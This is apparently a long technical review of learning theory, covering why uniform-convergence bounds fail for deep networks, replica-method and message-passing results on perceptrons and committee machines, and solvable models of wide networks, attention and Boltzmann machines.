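4. The reversed set is exactly as probable as the original. If the collection has probability at least 3/4, then at least half of all training sets belong to it together with their reversed partners. The hypothesis learned from one such set has almost no error on fresh inputs but 100 per cent error on the partner, so the bound is close to 1.

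The theorem holds for any ε > 0 and any δ up to 1/4. If D is large enough compared with P, the generalisation gap is at most ε, while the tightest bound is at least 1 − ε. The bound remains nearly vacuous even though every hypothesis left in the class has a test error below ε.

Nagarajan and Kolter's proof covers particular constructions and two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training and generalisation error in both directions. The reversed set produces a training error far above the generalisation error, a case that a one-sided bound would not need to exclude. Nagarajan and Kolter note that nearly all existing techniques are two-sided, and that their result doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The result also doesn't conflict with the theorem of Blumer and colleagues that learning requires a finite VC dimension. As *On the Generalization Mystery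 in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain how one algorithm performs on one distribution.

For a ReLU network, the evidence is partly experimental. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training points P grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the error on fresh points fell as 1/√P. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every point in this new set, which has the same distribution as the original. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small irregularities near the training points. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such irregularities,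 though the small gap between the classes may encourage them.

### Replies on behalf of uniform convergence

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted the negative result and even extended it to linear regression with more weights than examples. But they argued that one can apply uniform convergence to a different predictor, a surrogate that behaves like the learned one without its irregularities. The generalisation gap of the learned predictor is the sum of three terms:

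- the surrogate's own generalisation gap,
- the difference between the two predictors in generalisation error,
- the difference between them in training error.

Uniform convergence has to control only the generalisation gap of the surrogate, a predictor that stands in for the learned one. In linear regression, the surrogate is the smallest-weight fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from their labels. Negrea and colleagues showed that its gap vanishes uniformly under conditions on the inputs that make an exact fit harmless, and they recovered a known bound on the learned predictor's error. The surrogate can't be computed in practice because the noise is unknown, but the explanation doesn't require computing it.

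In their second example, the inputs are strings of bits, and the learned classifier is wrong only on strings that flip every bit of a training input. With 1,000 training examples of 100 bits each, its error is below 10^(−26), yet a set made up of those flipped strings makes the two-sided bound vacuous. The surrogate is built by discarding the first k bits of every training input and averaging over their possible values. Discarding 20 of the 100 bits is enough for their formula to bound the error by about 1.4 per cent.

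#### Only the students that fit the data

Another reply keeps the learned predictor but compares it only with others that have zero training error. The reversed set then does no harm, because the predictor doesn't fit it and is excluded from the comparison. Learning theory had always used this restriction when the class contains the target. The error-shell bound, which does contain a jump, also covers only students that fit all their examples. The new question was whether the restriction could work when the labels are noisy and an exact fit includes the noise.

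Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved that it can for linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Consider all weight vectors of length at most B that fit P noisy examples exactly. With high probability, none has an expected squared error much above B²·L/P, where L is the average squared length of an input. If the inputs vary a little in very many directions, the shortest exact fit has a length of about |w*| + σ·√(P/L), where w* is the teacher's weight vector and σ² is the noise variance. Substituting this for B gives

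(σ + |w*|·√(L/P))².

With |w*| = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the bound is 0.36 when L/P is 0.01 and 0.26 when L/P is 0.0001. As L/P goes to zero, the bound approaches 0.25, which is the teacher's error on noisy labels. The exact constant matters because a bound twice as large would approach 0.5 and couldn't show that fitting the noise is harmless.

Koehler and colleagues showed that, in this setting, small weights are enough to explain why every exact fit of nearly minimal length generalises well. They had no proof for other input distributions but saw no reason why a similar bound shouldn't hold more widely.

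#### Random weights and frozen layers

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a learner that draws new weights from a learned probability distribution for each prediction. The average gap between training and test error is at most roughly √(KL/2P), where P is the number of training examples and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the learned distribution is from one chosen before seeing the data. With 50,000 examples and a divergence of 5,000, the bound is 22 per cent, whatever the number of weights. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed bounds below 100 per cent for randomised networks of this kind with many more weights than examples.

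These bounds are useful, but they hold for the randomised network rather than the original one. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that the randomness may suppress the small irregularities that cause uniform convergence to fail. They also prove that PAC-Bayes bounds become nearly vacuous in their own examples.

In *Universal mean field upper bound for the generalisation gap*, the physicists Ariosto, Pacelli and colleagues (2022) proposed a different kind of bound. They used the replica method to calculate the generalisation gap of a network in which only the last layer learns, by minimising squared error. When the number of training examples P is much larger than the number of units N_out feeding the output, the gap is at most 2·N_out/P times the error of a network that always outputs zero. They then applied this formula to networks in which every layer learns. Their experiments agreed with it,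 including tests of three large convolutional networks on MNIST.

The step from frozen to trained layers is doubtful. The formula holds when the earlier layers are fixed in advance, but training sets those layers using the data, which is the problem that led Vapnik and Chervonenkis to uniform convergence. The small AlexNet in Zhang and colleagues' experiment has 192 units in its last hidden layer, so the formula would give a gap of 0.8 per cent for 50,000 examples. With random labels, the actual gap was 90 percentage points. That experiment measured classification error rather than squared error, but its result still seems hard to reconcile with a bound that holds for every possible teacher. Ariosto and colleagues acknowledge that their result lacks the rigour of a theorem.

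### Rates for a fixed distribution

The replies so far bound the gap for a particular kind of predictor. Bousquet and colleagues instead relaxed the guarantee. They still required learning to succeed for every distribution, but let the constants in the learning curve depend on the distribution. When the class contains the target, the only possible rates are then exponential, linear (1/P) and arbitrarily slow. An exponential rate means that, for each distribution, the error stays below C·e^(−cP) for some constants C and c.

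This approach separates the two perceptrons, which have the same VC dimension for real-valued inputs. At fixed N, the binary perceptron has finitely many students, so it learns exponentially fast, while the continuous one learns at the linear rate. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) extends the approach to targets outside the class by studying how fast the error approaches that of the best hypothesis. It also adds a category for rates that come arbitrarily close to a given rate without reaching it.

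None of these rates can show a jump like the one at α = 1.245. A rate describes the curve as P goes to infinity with N fixed, so α also goes to infinity, and every transition at a finite α falls in the early part of the curve. A large enough constant C can make the bound hold there whatever the curve does. For a binary perceptron with 1,000 weights, the simplest exponential bound becomes useful only at about 34,000 examples, long after the jump.

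A learning curve can also have an exponential rate without having a jump. For the conjunctions studied by Haussler and colleagues, the rate is exponential for every target, but their bound drops suddenly on the scale of log N only for some targets. Seeing the difference requires comparing the curves for many values of N on a common scale, which can't be done with a separate rate for each N.

Negrea and colleagues defined a form of uniform convergence in which the class and the distribution can both change with the sample size P, so the definition applies in the thermodynamic limit. But it requires the largest gap between training and generalisation error in the class to shrink to zero. In the binary perceptron at a fixed α, that gap stays above zero on both sides of the jump.

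## Proofs of the transitions, and the gap between data and algorithms (since 2017)

The replica calculation locates the binary perceptron's jump to zero error, which no uniform-convergence bound does, but it is not a proof. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017), Barbier, Krzakala and three colleagues proved the replica formula for the lowest error any learner can reach, and compared this error with that of a fast algorithm. Between about 1.25 and 1.49 examples per weight, the algorithm doesn't find the teacher even though the data determine it.

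### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to generalised linear models, in which a label depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum, possibly with noise. Perceptrons and linear regression both belong to this family. The main assumptions are:

- The teacher's weights are independent draws from one distribution with a finite third moment.
- The inputs are independent, with mean zero, variance one and bounded third moments. They needn't be normally distributed.
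- The output function is continuous almost everywhere, and very large outputs are rare.
- The labels are whole numbers, or else they contain at least a tiny amount of noise.
- The student knows the output function and the distribution of the teacher's weights.

The binary perceptron meets all of these. Barbier and colleagues place its jump at 1.249 examples per weight, while older papers give 1.245 for the same formula. They proved the formula but evaluated it numerically, without rigorous limits on the rounding errors. The theorem also shows only that the share of wrong weights goes to zero, whereas the union bound shows that no weight is wrong above 1.448 examples per weight.

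### From one hard problem to many easy ones

The proof connects the learning problem to two kinds of estimation problem, each with a single unknown number, without ever letting a number of replicas go to zero. In the first kind, the student is given one of the teacher's weights with random noise added. In the second, it is given a label computed from the sum of two random numbers, one known and one hidden. The information in each problem is an ordinary integral, and the replica formula consists of these integrals plus one simple term.

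1. Introduce a dial t. At t = 0 the student faces the real learning problem. As t rises, the labels depend less on the real inputs and more on fresh random numbers, while noisy copies of the weights become clearer. At t = 1 only the guessing games are left.
2. Calculate how fast the free entropy changes as the dial turns. For noiseless labels, this is the entropy of the version space, up to a constant. The rate of change contains the missing term of the replica formula and a remainder.
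3. The remainder is the average of a product. One of its factors is R − q(t), where R is the overlap of a random fitting student with the teacher and q(t) is a function that the mathematician may choose.
4. Show that R hardly fluctuates. As in the replica calculation, this relies on the teacher being statistically interchangeable with the other students that fit. If q(t) is always the average overlap, the remainder vanishes.
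5. One choice for the noise in the guessing games gives a lower bound on the free entropy, and another gives an upper bound. Both equal the replica formula.

The method is called adaptive interpolation, because the path from t = 0 to t = 1 adapts to the overlap along the way.

Step 4 fails with random labels because there is no teacher. In *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron*, Huang (2024) proved that a binary perceptron can store no more than 0.833 random patterns per weight, provided that an explicit function of two variables is never positive. Numerical plots support this condition. Ding and Sun had proved the matching lower bound in 2018, under a similar condition. Mathematicians thus proved the jump in learning before they could prove the storage capacity that Krauth and Mézard had calculated in 1989.

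### Approximate message passing

The algorithm in the comparison is approximate message passing (AMP), which grew out of equations that physicists used for disordered magnets. For each binary weight, it keeps an estimate between −1 and +1, where 0 means that both values are equally likely. Each round has four steps.

1. For every example, compute the weighted sum that the current estimates predict. Subtract a correction for the effect that this same example had on the estimates in the previous round.
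2. Compare the sum with the label, and calculate how far the sum should move. If a large sum already has the right sign, it should hardly move.
3. For every weight, multiply these shifts by the matching inputs and add them up over all examples. Together with the current estimate, the total gives a hint about the sign of the weight.
4. Replace each estimate with the average value of the weight given its hint. For binary weights this is the hyperbolic tangent of the hint.

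A round takes about 2·N·P multiplications, or 2.6 million for 1,000 weights and 1,300 examples, so it is cheap.

The correction in step 1 keeps an example's earlier influence from being counted as new evidence. As a result, in a large network the hint for a weight w is h·w plus normally distributed noise of variance h, where h is the strength of the hints. The whole algorithm can then be tracked with one number, R_t, which is the scalar product of the estimates and the teacher's weights after t rounds, divided by N. One of the two replica equations for binary weights gives h from α and R_t, and the other gives R_(t+1) from h. The replica calculation looks for a value of R that these equations leave unchanged, whereas AMP starts with R near 0 and in effect applies them repeatedly. This repeated application is called state evolution, and mathematicians have proved that it describes AMP exactly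 in the thermodynamic limit.

### Why the algorithm stops short

The table follows state evolution from R = 0 at two sample ratios, one on each side of 1.49.

| Round | R at α = 1.3 | R at α = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| End | 0.73 | 1 |

At α = 1.6 progress slows near R = 0.9 but does not stop, and R passes 0.99 in about the fifteenth round. At α = 1.3, R stops at 0.73. AMP predicts with the average of many plausible students, so its error is arccos(√R)/π, or about 17.5 per cent at this R. The same equations would converge to the teacher from any start above R ≈ 0.97, but a learner without prior knowledge of the teacher cannot start there.

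AMP can stop only at values of R where the free entropy in the replica formula is stationary. The best possible learner is at the stationary point with the highest free entropy, while AMP stops at the first one it reaches as R increases from zero. Between 1.249 and 1.493 examples per weight, the point with the highest free entropy is the teacher, but AMP stops at the poor, metastable state. That state disappears at 1.493, the spinodal.

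With continuous weights, R has exactly one fixed point at each α, so AMP converges to it from any start and reaches the best possible error. Barbier and colleagues found the same for a teacher with some weights equal to zero and the others normally distributed.

| Examples per weight | Lowest possible error | Error of AMP | Finding the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.249 | falls from 50% to 19% | the same | impossible |
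| 1.249 to 1.493 | 0 | falls from 19% to 11% | hard |
| above 1.493 | 0 | 0 | easy |

The replica papers of around 1990 had already located the point at 1.493 but gave it no algorithmic meaning. One of them argued that metastable states survive up to at least α = 1.628, and speculated that learners based on Gibbs sampling would fail below that value. If that is right, AMP needs fewer examples than these learners, which flip weights at random.

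### Wider gaps

Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, extended the proof to committees with a fixed number K of hidden units, but had to assume one technical condition they couldn't prove. They also derived a version of AMP for these networks.

For two hidden units with binary weights, the data determine the teacher from 1.54 examples per input, while AMP needs 1.99. Since there are two weights per input, 1.54 is only 0.77 examples per weight. This can be below the usual minimum of one label per binary weight because a tie between the two units counts as a third output. Ties occur half the time, so a label carries up to 1.5 bits.

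With many hidden units and continuous weights, the gap becomes very wide. The specialised state appears at 7.17 examples per weight and becomes the better one at 7.65. The optimal error then drops from a plateau and continues to fall as 1.25/α, where α is again the number of examples per weight. AMP stays on the plateau, and Aubin and colleagues concluded that it can't leave until the number of examples is of order K² times the number of inputs. Order K times the number of inputs is enough data in principle, so the ratio between what AMP needs and what is sufficient grows in proportion to K.

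They put the plateau at 28 per cent, while the best perceptron has an error of 20.6 per cent on the same task. Their figure is higher because it is half the mean squared error of the averaged prediction, which equals the error rate of one random student that fits the data. A majority vote of such students does as well as the perceptron.

The jump also occurs with more than two classes. In *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron*, Cornacchia, Mignacco and colleagues (2022) gave the teacher one weight vector per class and labelled each example with the class that had the largest weighted sum. With three classes and binary weights, the error jumps to zero at 2.45 examples per input, and AMP reaches zero error at 2.89. Both values are slightly less than double those for two classes, which is consistent with the student having to find k − 1 independent vectors for k classes.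 With normally distributed weights, the curve is smooth and AMP follows it.

A network's output can also contain information that helps an algorithm without lowering the amount of data needed in principle. Barbier and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU unit whose teacher has many zero weights. About half its outputs give the exact weighted sum of the inputs, and the rest are zeros, which reveal only that the sum was negative. The best possible learner gains nothing from the zeros, but AMP needs fewer examples when it uses them.

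### What "hard" means

State evolution proves that AMP fails in the hard range, but the proof doesn't cover other algorithms. Aubin and colleagues took the failure as a strong sign that no efficient algorithm works there, because no other method was known to beat AMP in such models when the student knows how the teacher was made. Barbier and colleagues conjectured the same for their models but called it "a formidable open question".

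There are good reasons for caution, and the clearest comes from a teacher that outputs the size of its weighted sum without the sign. If its N weights are continuous and there is no noise, AMP needs about 1.128 examples per weight. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, showed that N + 1 examples are enough for a polynomial-time algorithm, as an earlier paper had also found. The idea is roughly this:

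1. Any N + 1 input vectors in N dimensions are linearly dependent, so one can calculate coefficients with which they add up to zero.
2. With the same coefficients, the teacher's N + 1 weighted sums also add up to zero. The student knows their sizes, so only the signs are missing.
3. Finding the signs means finding small whole numbers that make a combination of known real numbers vanish. The LLL algorithm, a standard tool for lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), does this if the numbers have enough digits.
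4. With the signs known, ordinary linear equations give the weights.

*Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2019) had used the same tool for linear regression and for complex-valued teachers where only the magnitude of the output is observed. If a linear teacher has rational weights, a single noise-free example can be enough to recover them, because one real number with enough digits encodes all the weights.

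These methods depend on that precision. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) compares them to Gaussian elimination, which learns parities from perfect data but fails when a small fraction of labels is wrong. For a neuron with a cosine output, Song and colleagues' method tolerates noise of only about e^(−N³). They proved that any polynomial-time learner that tolerates noise shrinking as a power of N would also solve lattice problems on which modern cryptography relies. This is much stronger evidence of hardness than the failure of one algorithm, and such results are rare for learning problems of this kind.

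Some theorists test for hardness by checking whether low-degree polynomials of the data can solve a problem. *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (2021) points out that lattice methods don't refute this approach, since its supporters conjecture that such polynomials match any efficient algorithm only when every input contains a constant amount of noise. The binary perceptron's hard range is noise-free, so the conjecture doesn't cover it. But the perceptron's labels are single signs, which give inequalities instead of equations with many digits, so the four steps above don't apply. I would therefore be surprised if a lattice method solved it, though nobody has ruled out some other trick.

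### Solutions that typical-case theory overlooks

The hard range applies to finding the teacher's weights. Below that range, a student might accept any weights that fit the examples, and replica theory made this task look harder than it is. Its typical solutions are isolated, meaning that a student must change a finite fraction of its weights to get from one to another. Local search therefore seemed unlikely to find them, yet several simple algorithms found solutions in a time that grew almost in proportion to the size of the network.

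Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, explained the discrepancy. They repeated the replica calculation with extra weight on solutions that have many other solutions nearby. This revealed dense clusters that an ordinary average misses because they contain a vanishing share of all solutions. The algorithms end up in these clusters. A random walk from a solution found by the algorithms could travel a distance proportional to N by changing one weight at a time, while fitting every example at each step.

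With a teacher, the algorithms worked well except for α between roughly 1 and 1.5. The solutions they found also had a lower error than typical ones, and the calculated error for dense clusters matched simulations with 10,001 weights. The lower error makes sense if solutions with many neighbours tend to lie closer to the centre of the version space, where the majority vote lies. The teacher is an isolated solution, so searching for dense regions doesn't lead to it. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) reported the same pattern for weights with several discrete levels.

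#### A gap between solutions

Mathematicians have since used such geometry to prove limits on algorithms. A problem has the overlap gap property if any two solutions are either very similar or quite different, with nothing in between, even when they are solutions to slightly different training sets. A stable algorithm is one whose output changes only a little when the data do. As the training examples are replaced a few at a time, its output would move gradually away from the original solution. It would have to pass through distances that no two solutions can have, so the algorithm can't keep finding solutions.

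*On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina, 2026) estimates that the gap opens at 1.154 examples per weight in the binary teacher-student perceptron. The true value may be lower, because the paper's replica calculation becomes inconsistent for large groups of solutions. Up to this point, algorithms can reach a wide region of students that fit the examples. From 1.154 to 1.249, students other than the teacher still fit, but they are isolated.

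The wide region persists past 1.154, where its students start to make some training errors but still generalise better than typical students at the same temperature. Malatesta and colleagues reached it with a modified AMP that tolerates errors and gradually pushes each estimate towards −1 or +1. In their simulations, this worked throughout the hard range. So a learner can find a useful student there if it accepts some training errors, but it still doesn't find the teacher. Whether these wide regions keep algorithms from finding the teacher remains an open question.

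Whether typical students are isolated also depends on the loss function. When the loss is the same for every wrong answer, they are isolated at any temperature. When it rises smoothly from zero with the size of the mistake, for example in proportion to it, they are not isolated at positive temperature. A loss that favours students that get examples right by a wide margin can remove the isolation even at zero temperature, as Straziota and three colleagues found in 2025.

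### Why neither theory predicts a trained network

At 1.3 examples per weight, the bound based on the number of possible binary students limits the generalisation error to 41 per cent, but only for students that fit every example, which the efficient algorithms don't find. For students with training errors, the uniform bound allows a gap of 52 percentage points between training and generalisation error, which is too large to be useful. The Bayes-optimal error at this ratio is zero. Approximate message passing (AMP) has an error of 17.5 per cent, and the figure will differ for other algorithms.

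The bounds hold for any learner, and the Bayes-optimal curve is correct for a learner with unlimited computing time. Neither accounts for the starting point, the loss function or the update rule, and in the hard range the result depends on all three. State evolution accounts for them, but only for AMP, which is given the output function and the distribution of the teacher's weights.

Outside such ranges, ordinary training can come very close to the optimum. In the three-class problem with normally distributed weights, Cornacchia and colleagues found that minimising the standard cross-entropy loss with a well-chosen weight penalty performed almost as well as the Bayes-optimal learner. With binary weights and two classes, however, Barbier and colleagues found that logistic regression with carefully tuned penalties did not reach perfect generalisation anywhere near AMP's threshold.

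Barbier and colleagues also tested a teacher with binary weights that outputs +1 when its weighted sum is far from zero in either direction, and −1 otherwise. If both labels are equally common, each label carries one bit, and the data determine the teacher from one example per weight. AMP does no better than guessing up to 1.36 examples per weight and finds the rule from 1.566. A network with two hidden units could represent this rule. They trained a larger one, with two hidden layers of ReLUs, and it learned the rule only approximately, from considerably more examples than AMP needed.

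## Solvable models of wide networks and attention (2023–2026)

The exact results described so far cover labels that depend on one weighted sum of the inputs, or a small fixed number of them. Hidden layers in practical networks are often about as wide as the input. Since 2023, theorists have extended the calculations to layers of that width, and to a simplified version of the attention layers in language models.

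### Why width is an obstacle

The replica method works for a committee with few hidden units because a few overlaps describe the network. With K hidden units there are K² overlaps between the student's units and the teacher's. If K stays fixed while the number of inputs N grows, one set of overlap values outweighs all the others, and the calculation only has to find that set. If K grows in proportion to N, the number of overlaps grows as N², as fast as the number of weights. A network with 1,000 inputs and 500 hidden units has 500,000 weights and 250,000 overlaps, so using overlaps simplifies the problem very little.

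The number of examples P also has to grow as N² to keep the number of examples per weight fixed. In *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2023) calculated that when P grows only in proportion to N, no method does better than a suitable linear regression, even if the teacher is a deep nonlinear network.

Splitting the teacher's output into a linear part, a quadratic part made of products of two inputs, and higher-order parts shows why. The linear part has N coefficients and the quadratic part about N²/2. A number of examples proportional to N is enough to learn only the linear part, and the rest acts like noise in the labels. Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová found numerically that a network's error can go to zero with on the order of N² examples. Kernel methods, which combine features fixed in advance, still learn only the linear and quadratic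 parts with that many examples.

Making the network much wider than this simplifies the theory but removes the effect being studied. In an infinitely wide network with the usual scaling, training barely changes the hidden weights, and the network behaves like a kernel method. This is called lazy learning. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, point out that practical networks are often far from this limit.

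### Hidden units that square their sums

In *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024) solved the first case in which the number of examples is of order N². Each hidden unit squares its weighted sum, and the network outputs the average of the squares. Expanding the squares makes the output a weighted sum of all products of two inputs. The coefficients form a symmetric N × N matrix, and the labels are linear in its entries, so the problem is a linear regression with an unknown matrix in place of an unknown vector.

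Without label noise, the lowest possible error reaches zero when P/N² equals κ − κ²/2, where κ is the number of hidden units per input. From κ = 1 onwards, the threshold stays at ½. For 1,000 inputs this gives:

| Hidden units | Weights | Examples needed | Examples per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 500,000 | 375,000 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.50 |
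| 2,000 | 2,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.25 |

The threshold matches the number of free entries in the matrix. It is lower than the number of weights because many settings of the weights give the same function: rotating the hidden units' weight vectors into mixtures of one another leaves the sum of the squares unchanged. As a result, no student unit corresponds to a particular teacher unit, and the units do not specialise. The error falls continuously to zero, as in the noiseless linear perceptron.

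When there are far fewer hidden units than inputs, the curve has another transition near its start. The error stays at the value it has with no data until there is half an example per weight. It then falls as 4a(1 − a), where a is the number of examples per weight, and reaches zero at a = 1.

Maillard and colleagues combined approximate message passing with a step that removes noise from the estimated matrix. In every case they examined, the theory predicts that this algorithm reaches the lowest possible error, so they found no hard range. Runs with 100 and 200 inputs agreed closely with the formula.

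Maillard and colleagues also trained the network by gradient descent. Without label noise, the error from a single random start was almost exactly twice the optimal error, and averaging the predictions from 64 starts brought it close to the optimum. A student drawn at random from those that fit the data would show the same factor of two, so they conjecture that gradient descent samples such students when the labels are noiseless. With noisy labels, the error of the averaged predictions stayed above the optimum, and with enough data all starts led to the same function.

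The formula comes from the replica method. Maillard and colleagues also outlined a three-step proof. They proved the last step and left the first two as conjectures.

### Other activations bring specialisation back

In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) studied networks with other activation functions and with more than one hidden layer. The teacher has random weights and produces noisy labels. The student has the same architecture and makes the best possible use of the data.

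Their theory predicts two phases. With few examples, the student learns the linear part of the teacher's output and some of the quadratic part, but none of its hidden units resembles a particular teacher unit. The error in this phase is the same for binary and normally distributed weights, so Barbier and colleagues call the phase universal. Above a critical ratio, the hidden units specialise, as they do in committee machines.

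The shape of the curve depends on the activation. The S-shaped tanh has no quadratic part, so the error stays flat in the universal phase. It then drops suddenly if all hidden units connect to the output with the same weight. The ReLU has a quadratic part, and its error already falls before specialisation begins.

The jump with tanh has the same cause as in the sigmoidal committees. A little specialisation reduces entropy by more than the gain in accuracy can offset. In a ReLU committee with far fewer hidden units than inputs, specialisation was gradual because it also helped the student learn the quadratic part. A wide student can learn much of the quadratic part without specialising, which is probably why training can also get stuck in wide ReLU networks.

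#### Strong units and early layers come first

The labels depend more strongly on hidden units with larger output weights. Barbier and colleagues tested a teacher whose output weights took two sizes, one three times the other. The units with the larger weights specialised first. In a tanh network with half as many hidden units as inputs, the others specialised at about ten examples per weight. The second transition lowered the error much less than the first, as one would expect, since the half of the units with the larger weights produce 90 per cent of the output's variance. If the output weights follow a normal distribution, the theory predicts an endless series of transitions, from the units with the largest weights to those with the smallest.

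In a tanh network with two hidden layers, the first hidden layer specialises before the second. The second layer receives its inputs from the first, so its weights can't match the teacher's until some of the first layer's units do. With half as many units in each layer as inputs, the second layer starts to specialise at about 3.7 examples per weight. The change is abrupt if all output weights are equal and smoother if they vary. Teachers with two hidden layers were harder to learn than those with one, even with the same number of examples per weight.

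For networks with three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues worked out the theory only for activations with no linear or quadratic part. In those networks, all layers specialise at the same ratio.

#### Training stops in the universal phase

Barbier and colleagues tested the formulas with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples students with the probabilities the theory assumes. When they started runs at the teacher's weights, using 200 inputs, the results closely followed the predicted curve for specialised students. This confirms that such students exist and have the predicted error, but not that a learner can find them.

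When the output weights were all equal or took only a few values, however, the error in runs from random weights quickly fell to its value in the universal phase and stayed there for a time that grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, also got stuck. For normally distributed output weights, the tests were inconclusive about whether specialisation is hard to reach.

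In the ReLU network, Adam plateaued at twice the optimal error of the universal phase, the same error as a single randomly sampled student. Half of that error comes from the student's own random deviation, and averaging s independent students divides this half by s. The error of the average is therefore (1 + 1/s) times the optimum. Barbier and colleagues trained students with 500 hidden units on a teacher with 100, and the students' error was close to that of an average over five students, or 1.2 times the optimum. The extra width reduced the error but did not lead to specialisation.

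#### How firm the theory is

The theory uses the replica method and assumes that the outputs of the teacher and several sampled students on the same new input are jointly normal. This assumption held well in a direct test with 300 inputs. For networks with one hidden layer and no quadratic part, Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the formulas are exact, and they have a partial proof for a special case.

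Barbier and colleagues are less sure about activations with a quadratic part. For the network that squares its sums, their equations seem to predict specialisation when there are fewer hidden units than inputs. This contradicts the rotation argument above and a rigorous result by other researchers. The predicted free entropy is off by at most about 1 per cent, so the contradiction may come from numerical error, but they can't rule out that the theory is only approximate here.

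### Attention by position or by meaning

A language model represents a text as a list of vectors called tokens. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens. The weights can depend on the tokens' positions, for example by putting all the weight on the previous token, or on their content.

In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) analysed a single layer of this kind. Each sentence has a fixed number of tokens, and each token is a random vector with N components. The student adds a fixed positional vector to each token, multiplies the result by a trainable matrix, and compares the products with one another to obtain the weights of the mixture. Language models use two such matrices, one for queries and one for keys. Cui and colleagues used a single matrix for both, with a small,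 fixed number of columns.

The teacher mixes tokens partly by content and partly by position. The student minimises its squared training error plus a penalty on large weights, and the number of training sentences grows in proportion to N. This loss has a positional minimum, where attention depends on position, and a semantic minimum, where it depends on content. The positional minimum is lower until the ratio of training sentences to N passes a threshold, above which the semantic minimum is lower. The threshold depends on how much of the teacher's mixing is positional.

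The order is plausible given how many unknowns each rule has. A positional rule needs one number for each pair of positions, and a sentence of fixed length has few pairs. A rule based on content needs directions in an N-dimensional space, and learning them takes a number of examples proportional to N.

As in the binary perceptron, the best solution changes because one valley becomes deeper than another. But here they are valleys of the training loss itself, so the number of students in each has no effect. Neither solution has to be perfect for the change to occur.

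Cui and colleagues compared the attention layer with a linear model that can mix tokens only by position. The attention layer outperforms the linear model by using the tokens' content, but only with enough training data.

The paper calls its equations for the training loss and test error a result rather than a theorem. The equations describe the minima but do not determine which one gradient descent finds from a random start. In a separate experiment on a counting task, solutions that used different mechanisms coexisted as distinct local minima.

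### Learning a distribution without labels

The same methods apply to generative models, which learn to produce new examples like those in the training set. A Boltzmann machine assigns an energy to every possible example, and examples with lower energy are more probable. In the teacher-student version, one machine generates unlabelled training examples, and a second is trained on them to recover the first machine's weights.

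Normally distributed data with extra variance θ in one hidden direction are a simple example of how this kind of learning can begin. A natural student picks the direction in which the training examples vary most. By a standard result on random matrices, its overlap R with the true direction is zero until the number of examples per input, α, reaches 1/θ². After that,

R² = (1 − 1/(αθ²)) / (1 + 1/(αθ)).

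For θ = 1, the overlap R is 0 up to α = 1, then 0.22 at α = 1.1, 0.58 at α = 2 and 0.77 at α = 4. The transition is continuous. Reversing the hidden direction leaves the data unchanged, so a small overlap helps only in proportion to R², as in the parity machine with two hidden units.

Trained machines can go through several transitions. In *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026) solved the training dynamics of a machine whose energy is quadratic in its units, using random matrix theory and dynamical mean-field theory, the method that Li and Goldenfeld applied to the linear perceptron. The strongest directions in the machine's weights align with the data one after another, and each alignment produces a transition. Such cascades occur during training and also as settings such as regularisation strength change. Tulinski and colleagues connected the transitions to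 a double descent of the error as regularisation changes.

Thériault's *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) studies restricted Boltzmann machines, in which hidden units connect only to the units that represent the data. The work on this model first appeared in *Modeling Structured Data Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024) and derives its formulas with the replica method. If the weights of the teacher's hidden units are unrelated to one another, the number of hidden units doesn't affect how well the student learns them. A student with more hidden units than it needs aligns only some of them with the teacher's. If the teacher's units resemble one another, the student learns them in increasing detail as the amount of data grows, and permutation symmetry breaks in the process.

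### A jump with continuous weights

In the ordinary perceptron, continuous weights always give a smooth learning curve. In *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*, Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026) found that changing the output function alone can produce a jump. Their perceptron is a quantum circuit whose output is the sign of sin(λh), where h is the weighted sum, scaled to have variance 1, so the label alternates between +1 and −1 in stripes of width π/λ. An ordinary computer can simulate the circuit, and Benatti and colleagues attribute the jump to the stripes rather than to anything inherently quantum.

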